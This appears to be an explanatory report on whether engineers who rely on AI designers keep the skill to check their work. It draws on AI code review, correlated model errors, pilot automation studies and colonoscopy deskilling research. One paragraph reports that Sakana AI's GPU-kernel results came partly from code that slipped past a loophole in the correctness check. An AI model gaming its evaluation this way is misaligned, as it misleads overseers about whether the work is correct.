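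By 2026, AI reviewers were finding real errors in code that experts had written with great care. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that an OpenAI model specialising in security found several programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, the part every Lean proof depends on. This is strong evidence that AI can find subtle faults, but it doesn't show how many the model missed, and a firm would need to know that before dropping its human reviewers.

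AI reviewers have done less well when they had too much in common with the designer. In *Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!*, Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Infineon had agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, design five small circuits and write assertions about them, while other agents criticised the output. A proof tool then found 52 counterexamples to the 115 assertions. Each counterexample showed that a circuit and an assertion disagreed, and engineers spent 15 to 40 minutes per design working out which was wrong. The team derived circuits and assertions from one specification so that the two would not diverge. That removes some false alarms but, as with ChipOmni's tests, a misreading of the specification that affected both would produce no counterexample.

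In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025), an AI agent wrote the modules of several simple processors and a test for each module. The early results on separate modules were impressive, but tests of whole processors "invariably revealed critical failures". In one processor, the module that decodes instructions and the module that executes them used different numerical codes for the same instructions. A test written to match one module could not reveal the conflict, which appeared when the assembled processor was run alongside a separate model of what each instruction should do.

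The evaluation can also be flawed. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written code for graphics processors that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside engineers tried the code and found that some of the reported speed-ups were evaluation errors. One routine was slower than the standard one. Sakana acknowledged that a loophole in its evaluation program had let code avoid the correctness check. The engineers had become suspicious because they knew roughly how fast such code could run.

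### When two checks miss the same flaws

A firm might hope to make up for imperfect reviewers by using two. Whether that works depends on this product:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two AI reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 flaws and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 90 of the 100 the first missed, and 10 escape both. Now suppose that 50 of the flaws come from a misreading of the specification that both reviewers are prone to, and both miss all 50. Each still misses 100 flaws, so it misses 50 of the other 950. About 3 of those escape both reviewers by chance, which brings the total to about 53. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each still catches 90 percent of the flaws.

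| Checks applied to 1,000 flaws | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 100 |
| Two, with unrelated misses | 10 |
| Two, with 50 shared blind spots | about 53 |
| Three, with the same 50 blind spots | about 50 |
| One AI reviewer and a person who catches 60%, with unrelated misses | 40 |

Evidence suggests that language models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random errors would coincide only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Answering questions differs from reviewing designs, so the 60 percent can't be used directly in the formula, but it is a reason not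 to assume by default that models' misses are unrelated.

Even proof checkers can fail together. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura traced this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and the nanoda bug was already gone from its current version. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later there were several such cases. OpenAI's model had found mistakes in the kernel that allowed further faulty proofs, and nanoda rejected all of those proofs. Lean's developers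 have since tried to build in independence deliberately. They also ship con-leche in a second programming language, so that a bug in one compiler is unlikely to affect both versions.

A human reviewer can provide this kind of independence without being especially good at finding flaws. In the table, a person who misses 40 percent of flaws is a far worse reviewer than either AI, but adding that person leaves 40 escaped faults, while adding the second AI leaves 53. This is true only if the person's misses are unrelated to the AI's, which is doubtful if they begin by reading the AI's explanation of why the design is right. If the person's skills decline until they catch fewer than about 47 percent of the flaws the first AI missed, adding the second AI becomes the better choice.

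## Why might engineers who stop designing get worse at checking?

An engineer who stops designing may forget how to do it, and a graduate who never starts may never learn. Either may also know enough to catch a flaw but still let it through, because they no longer look closely or because they give up when a check gets hard. All four failures let the same flaw into the finished product, so a firm that counts only the flaws that get through can't tell which failure caused them. The firm needs to know, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

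### Forgetting

Psychologists study forgetting by training people in a task, testing them, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 such results, covering 8,719 people. They expressed the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

change in skill = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

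A change of −1 means that after the break the average person does only as well as someone who ranked about 84th out of 100 at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
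| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large, but the table doesn't show how any one person's skill changes over time, because each row comes from different studies with different tasks. The apparent recovery in the second month presumably doesn't mean that people regained skill without practice. Half of the results involve breaks of a week or less, and 88 percent of the data came from laboratories.

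Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task, with discouraging results for people who check designs. Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, showed an average loss of 1.15, against 0.75 for physical tasks. The loss was also larger on tasks scored on accuracy (1.00) than on tasks scored on speed (0.32), and losing accuracy may harm checking more than losing speed. Having only to recognise a mistake doesn't seem to help a checker much, since the loss was 0.85 on recognition tests and 0.96 on recall tests.

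The table may overstate the early losses, at least for some skills. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on literature from the same period but included only skills with a physical component. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week, far less than the 1.01 in the table, though the loss again exceeded one standard deviation after six months. The journal article *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports, estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months without using the skill. That estimate covers skills like inserting a breathing tube and may not apply to judging a bending moment.

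Many of these experiments stopped training once someone had performed the task without error once or a few times. A structural engineer of fifty, by contrast, has sized beams for decades, and earlier reviews found that practice beyond the point of competence slows forgetting. Arthur and colleagues had too little data on such extra practice to measure its effect well. Their averages probably overstate how much such an engineer would forget, though they may suit one who took a single course in hand calculation and then never used it.

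### Never having learned

Suppose a graduate engineer models the supports of a beam incorrectly. A senior colleague sends the calculation back, and from then on she asks about the joints. If an AI builds the model instead and usually gets it right, she never makes and corrects that mistake herself, so nothing prompts her to ask about the joints when the AI gets the supports wrong.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from classrooms. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version of the tutor that guided students reduced the harm but did not remove it. The students were solving problems, though, not looking for faults in someone else's solutions. The experiment supports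 the claim that help can prevent learning but leaves open how much of the missing knowledge a checker would need.

The graduate is also unlikely to notice what she lacks. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95 to 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. If a firm asks its junior engineers whether they feel able to check an AI's work, they will probably say yes, even if they can't.

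### Not looking

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. *Complacency* means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both and explained them largely in terms of attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine, as when an engineer has forty AI-written changes to approve before a meeting. Both experts and novices became complacent, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

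People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described it in 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which cites their work among others, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of their targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

Even experts can miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the cases the radiologists read in that period contained cancer, and they missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. Half of these cases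 had cancer, and the six missed 12 percent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six.

The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and in the second the radiologists also knew they were in a study. Still, loss of skill can't explain the result, since they were practising specialists throughout. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

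People may need to see each kind of flaw fairly often to keep finding it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 forbidden items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that turned up more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that turned up less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches naming errors and missing tests could therefore still be badly prepared to notice a wrong assumption about how a beam is supported.

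Engineers have an advantage over people who click through images, because they can usually reopen a design file after reviewing it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they have the chance. But engineers will reopen a file only if they have second thoughts.

A more accurate AI makes all this worse, even for diligent engineers. Suppose an engineer feels uneasy about 90 percent of flawed circuit blocks and 5 percent of sound ones. If 20 blocks in 1,000 are flawed, she will doubt 18 flawed blocks and 49 sound ones, so roughly one doubt in four is right. If a better AI leaves only 2 flawed blocks, she will doubt an average of 1.8 flawed blocks and 50 sound ones, so only one doubt in 29 is right. Her judgement is as good as before, but following up her doubts is now a poor use of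 her time, so she learns to dismiss them, including some that are correct.

Fewer flaws can still more than make up for weaker checking. But a firm that relies on a catch rate it measured when flaws were common will overestimate how much its reviewers protect it. If a software update then makes the AI worse, its reviewers may go on approving designs at their usual pace for some time.

### Giving up sooner

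A check can also fail because the checker gives up. Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, then lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so participants could type "answer?" to get the answer. The other group worked alone throughout. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a decision not to try.

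The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could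 have been due to chance. Both differences were clear in the reading experiment.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, even though they had scored about the same on the pretest.

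None of this shows that engineers will lose their persistence. The participants had used AI for about ten minutes, they earned the same whether they tried or not, and some may have resented losing a useful tool. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) also conclude that existing studies have not established a persistent decline.

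The explanation Liu and colleagues propose does fit engineering, though. They suggest that AI changes how long people think a task should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. Infineon's engineers needed 15 to 40 minutes per design to work out whether the circuit or the assertion was wrong. Someone used to getting answers in seconds could stop after five minutes, even if they knew how to do the work.

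### Matching the remedy to the failure

Practice should help an engineer who has forgotten something. A graduate who never learned it needs teaching first, including the chance to get designs wrong and repair them. The radiologists' results suggest that neither does much for inattention. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. This also produced more false alarms. For engineers, it would mean deliberately inserting faults into the designs they check. To keep engineers from giving up, it is worth trying AI tools that hold back the full answer, given the results for people who asked for hints, but the evidence is thin.

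A firm could return a flawed design to the engineer who approved it and tell her it contains an error, to get some idea of whether she lacks the skill to find it or wasn't applying that skill. If she now finds the error, she had the skill but wasn't using it, and a refresher course wouldn't help her. If she can't find it, her earlier work should show whether she used to catch errors of that kind.

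### Does reviewing keep itself up?

Forgetting and never-skilling make engineers worse at checking only if checking draws on the skill of designing. But reviewing could be a separate skill, which engineers learn and maintain by reviewing. They would then be able to hand the design work to AI without losing any skill they need for checking.

Radiologists become expert at finding tumours without making them, which offers some support for the idea that engineers could learn to check designs without producing them. *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*, an article on the radiology site AuntMinnie, describes a University of Sydney study in which radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year were less accurate than those who read more. *Reading volume affects mammography performance* adds that 1,000 is more than twice the number the United States requires. The difference in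 accuracy may be partly because better readers take on more work. But if reading more mammograms does improve accuracy, seeing more cancers can't be the whole reason, because 1,000 screening mammograms contain only about three. Radiologists must also be learning what healthy tissue looks like, and an engineer might learn something similar from reading hundreds of sound designs.

Arthur and colleagues note that how well people recognise something is often unrelated to how well they recall it. They also found much less skill loss when the later test resembled the original training (0.94 against 2.07), although only four results came from tests that differed. On that evidence, engineers who will review designs should practise reviewing them.

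However, the comparison with radiology is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist reading a mammogram usually forms her own diagnosis, while an engineer reviewing an AI's design starts with an answer in front of her. The Sydney study suggests that diagnosing maintains the skill of diagnosing. The engineering equivalent would be analysing the structure from scratch, which is much closer to designing than to approving.

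How much the loss of design practice matters depends on the flaw. An engineer can probably stay good at spotting visible flaws, such as a sharp inner corner on a bracket, by looking at designs. But to catch a beam that is too small, she has to estimate how big it should be, which is a small design task. Reviewing gives her practice at this only if she makes the estimate herself, and an engineer who approves a design without comment may not have made one.

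An engineer might still build up such expectations by reviewing alone, if she found out when she was wrong. Designers often find out within hours, when a simulation fails. If an AI gets 2 blocks in 1,000 wrong and an engineer reviews 200 a year, she will see a flawed one about every two and a half years, and if she misses it, she may never find out. Reviewing alone therefore probably maintains her skill best while the designs still contain enough mistakes to learn from.

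## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers have tested what they can still do without it. On a modern airliner, an autopilot moves the controls, while a flight management computer tracks the aircraft along its route and sets up the next step. Pilots supervise both and take over when something fails, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. The industry worries a good deal about hand-flying. *ICAO Study* (Massy-Beresford and Broderick) reports that a working group of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found many pilots weak at hand-flying and too reliant on automated systems. In simulators, though, pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying than with moving the controls.

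### Sixteen pilots without the computer

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, including 623 in the past year. To test hand-flying, the researchers had them steer along a programmed route, sometimes with a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls) and sometimes with only the basic instruments. To test navigation, they took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate with charts and radio beacons, a method all 16 had learned thoroughly but no longer practised.

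Only large deviations counted as errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed, or flying far enough off course to move the course needle to the end of its scale.

| Skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying, basic instruments only | Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| | Hold altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
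| | Hold speed during arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| | Stay on the descent path to the runway | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| | Hold speed after abandoning a landing | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Navigating without the computer | Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| | Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| | Fly the right heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| | Identify the point for abandoning a landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |

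Some of the hand-flying errors have little to do with lost skill, since speed also strayed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot flying. The exception is speed after an abandoned landing, a hectic few moments in which pilots missed 12 of 32 targets without the flight director and only 2 of 32 with it. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions, but its table and odds ratio agree on this reading.)

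Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error. The others still knew how to work the radio equipment, and nearly all of them tuned it correctly. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner and colleagues attributed the serious mistakes to pilots failing to go back to the chart, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next. The flight management computer normally does most of this for them.

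The researchers also made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

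Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but fewer followed them up, even though the cockpit had other altimeters and heading indicators that worked. All five pilots who didn't compare altimeters left their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling failures in training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

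These tables can't show whether the pilots' skills declined, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group that still navigated by hand. Finding the point at which to abandon a landing may be harder to begin with than holding a course. The case that skills declined relies on older work. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. The laboratory averages that Arthur and colleagues compiled also show larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

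Inattention could explain part of the result too. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that such pilots had stopped following what the computer does and so lost the ability to do it themselves. But these pilots may simply have been paying less attention that day.

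### Recent practice or long experience?

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) looks only at hand-flying and reaches a gloomier conclusion. In the study, 126 pilots from one European airline flew an approach to a runway without autopilot or flight director. The airline picked the pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots may be quicker to volunteer. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalyses the same flights and describes the four groups.

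| Group | Pilots | Flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Comparing these groups can separate the effect of recent practice from that of total experience. Short-haul captains have more than three times the hours of short-haul first officers but land about as often. Rank had only a minor effect on hand-flying, whereas captains would have been clearly better if accumulated hours maintained the skill, or clearly worse if it simply declined after flight school. Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul mattered much more. In the most demanding part of the approach, from 1,000 down to 270 feet, short-haul pilots were off the ideal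 path by about 0.15 dots on average and long-haul pilots by about 0.29. A dot is a mark on the cockpit display, and a pilot who strays by more than one dot fails the licensing standard.

In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limit at some point, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. This comparison probably includes many of the same pilots as the larger one, so it shows how often pilots failed more than it independently supports the finding.

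Aircraft type confounds the comparison. All the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320, and all the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is over four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the licensing limits are the same for both, but the experiment can't rule out that the larger aircraft is harder to fly precisely. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots make few landings partly because their flights are long, and short-haul pilots have autopilots too. The subtitle of *Flying the Needles* attributes the loss of skill to flight deck automation, but the comparison is better evidence that hand-flying needs practice than that automation is why pilots get less of it.

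*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found no difference between 12 pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft and 18 pilots of smaller ones. An examiner graded them from 1 to 5, a coarse scale that could easily have missed small differences in how accurately they flew. But both groups did badly. Average grades on five manoeuvres without automation ranged from under 2.4 to 3.2, below the licence standard of 4. All 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a set of such manoeuvres on basic instruments.

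Hand-flying most likely gets less precise without practice but usually stays good enough, except when a lot happens at once. Casner and colleagues mainly compared skills within the same pilots, and found that they flew by hand better than they navigated. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different pilots, and found that those with less recent practice flew less precisely. These findings are compatible, partly because the two teams measured different things. A long-haul pilot who averages 0.29 dots off the path is noticeably less precise than a short-haul colleague, but Casner and colleagues would count the deviation only if the needle reached the end of its scale. They also had no frequently practised group to compare with their 747 pilots, so their study could not show a gap between the two. They still call the pilots' hand-flying skills somewhat rusty and recommend more practice.

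### Which mental skills fade?

"Cognitive skill" covers abilities as different as remembering a menu and planning a descent. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues tried to separate these abilities in *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They had 24 pilots fly a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had last flown an airliner 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight had last flown one 12 to 24 months earlier.

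Pilots who had been away from flying still understood how an aircraft performs and remembered the terrain and traffic around the two airports. They had more trouble with the automation. They picked the wrong autopilot modes, or knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight computer held it. Their skill at gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to fade more than their skill at predicting, planning and communicating. One pilot who had been away for more than a year admitted to having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

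With eight pilots per group, the study can't support much more than suggestions. If none of the current pilots made a particular mistake, at least five of the eight longest-absent pilots would have to make it for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A weakness that affects one pilot in ten would be missing from a group of eight 43 percent of the time, so the study can't establish that planning skill lasts. The absent pilots were also between 7 and 17 years older on average than current pilots of the same aircraft. Half of all 24 pilots entered a holding pattern into the computer incorrectly, and time away can't explain this because the error was equally common in every group.

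Eleven of the absent pilots came back five months later. Air traffic control asked them to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet within three minutes, and three of the five who accepted got the required rate of climb wrong. Lubold and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to estimate fades. But their worked answer is 1,666 feet per minute, and the correct rate for climbing 6,000 feet in three minutes is 2,000. The result is little evidence of fading skill unless they marked the pilots against the correct figure.

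All of this concerns people who had stopped flying, whereas an engineer who uses AI still works every day. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, studied a closer case, flight planning. She and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, had students learn to work out headings, speeds and fuel with a circular slide rule, training until they got everything right on a practice test. The students then did five sets of problems, two weeks apart. They all used the slide rule for the first and last sets, and what they did in the middle three depended on their group. The 46 students who finished scored as follows.

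| Method in the three middle sessions | First session | Last session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule (18 students) | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Alternating (12) | 83% | 47% | −36 points |
| Automated calculator (16) | 77% | 37% | −40 points |

Using the calculator clearly did not replace practice with the slide rule, although the difference between −20 and −40 was barely statistically significant. No group spent the eight weeks between the first and last sessions doing nothing, so the results don't show whether the calculator was any better than a break. Even the students who used the slide rule throughout, and who never found out which answers were wrong, got worse. Most of their decline came before the second session, and they then held steady.

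Six pilots whom Volz and Dorneich interviewed were happy to let software do the exact arithmetic, but thought people should first learn to do it by hand, because that teaches them to estimate a result and notice when a figure looks wrong. Structural engineers make the same claim about sizing beams. It is plausible, but the experiment scored calculations and did not test whether students could spot an error in the software's output.

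### How far do pilots resemble engineers who check?

Casner and colleagues' pilots could still handle the aircraft, but they lost track of where they were and, when instruments failed, didn't follow up readings they had themselves called wrong. These results on navigation and failed instruments matter more here than the one on hand-flying, which has no close counterpart in design checking. They give some reason to doubt that engineers who stop designing will lose only fluency and keep their judgement, since the pilots' losses were closer to the reverse.

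Some of these findings don't carry over to engineers, who have days where pilots have seconds. Lubold and colleagues' absent pilots were 5 to 8 seconds slower to act on one request, a delay that wouldn't matter in engineering, and an engineer who forgets where a piece of information is can look it up. But more time might not have helped the pilots who read out an altitude and then stayed where they were, or those who said the altimeter was wrong and didn't look at another. An engineer with a week to spare can skip a check just as easily. Colleagues are probably a better safeguard than time, since an engineering firm can have a second person look at the same drawing. The copilot in Casner and colleagues' simulator was told not to point out anything unusual, so the pilots might have done better with a real crew member beside them.

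Pilots also have to take over from a machine, whereas engineers have to judge what it has produced. Most of these experiments tested the pilot's task, by removing the automation and asking people to do its job. If an engineer's AI stops working, the design can usually wait until the AI is running again. The failed-instrument tests come closest to design checking, because the pilots could see a machine's output and had to decide whether to believe it. But the evidence from them is thin, since they covered only three faults and 16 pilots and had no comparison group.

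Pilots are better placed than engineers in other ways. An aircraft that nears a stall shakes the controls in the pilot's hands, but a drawing has no such warning for an undersized beam. Airlines also retest their pilots in simulators, in some cases several times a year, so even the long-haul captains had some regular practice. All of Casner and colleagues' pilots had learned to navigate by hand before a computer did it for them, and the researchers warn that hand-flying may not hold up so well if airlines cut back on that early training. Their results are therefore much more relevant to a structural engineer of fifty than to a graduate who has never sized a beam. Volz's students, who lost a good part of their accuracy within two weeks, may be a better guide to a graduate who learned hand calculation in a single course.

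## What has AI done to doctors' unaided performance?

Some clinics recorded how well their doctors performed before AI arrived, so researchers can compare the same doctors before and after. Casner and colleagues could not do this with their pilots. Most of these comparisons come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths that could become cancer. The AI analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel wall and judges what is in each box.

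### A fall at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 doctors studied had each already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the AI was installed, it was on for some days and off for others. In the three months before its arrival, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 AI-free examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648.

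The study also reports the change as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma (the share of examinations with one divided by the share without) fell from 0.40 to 0.29, a ratio of 0.73. After adjusting for differences between doctors and for patients' age and sex, the ratio is 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it.

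The doctors' workload also changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out. Those times would show whether the doctors had hurried, but not whether they did so because of the workload or because they trusted the AI.

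Zhou's main concern is that the two groups of patients differed. Adjusting for the differences that the researchers could measure only moved the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.69, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The results with the AI switched on are ambiguous too. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than on AI-free days but less than before they had any AI. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped a little, or because the doctors had got worse. A clinic that never received the AI could have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study had none.

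Margondai and colleagues also object that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the secondary outcomes, which did not fall significantly. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the fall was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, no less often than before. That is mildly reassuring, but they find so few that the data can't rule out a fall in detection of nearly half.

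The detection rate also fell very unevenly. Among the five women in the study, it dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Five doctors therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, but five is too few to tell whether sex had anything to do with the difference.

If the doctors did get worse, Budzyń and colleagues suspect it was because they became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who get used to relying on AI to mark polyps may keep searching less actively when it is off. They probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas, because they still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and Osmani doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

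van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, describe a more benign possibility that they call skill reallocation: doctors practise constant scanning less and put the attention into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. An engineer who hands over design altogether loses far more practice than these doctors did, so the study is a poor guide to how much such an engineer would forget.

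### No clear loss in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Six had done more than 1,000 before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 millimetres, so the percentages below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

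| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but that doesn't mean they lost nothing. The intervals show how large a loss the data leave room for. To turn an odds ratio into a detection rate, multiply the earlier odds by it and convert back:

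later rate = (odds ratio × earlier odds) ÷ (1 + odds ratio × earlier odds)

The experienced doctors' earlier odds were 0.39. The bottom of their interval, 0.76, gives a later rate of 23.1 percent, and the top gives 30.6 percent. The less experienced doctors' interval runs from 27.0 to 38.6 percent. The trial therefore makes a loss of more than about five percentage points unlikely in either group, but a loss of three or four points would fit the data. A loss of that size would mean that three or four more patients in every hundred went home with an undetected polyp.

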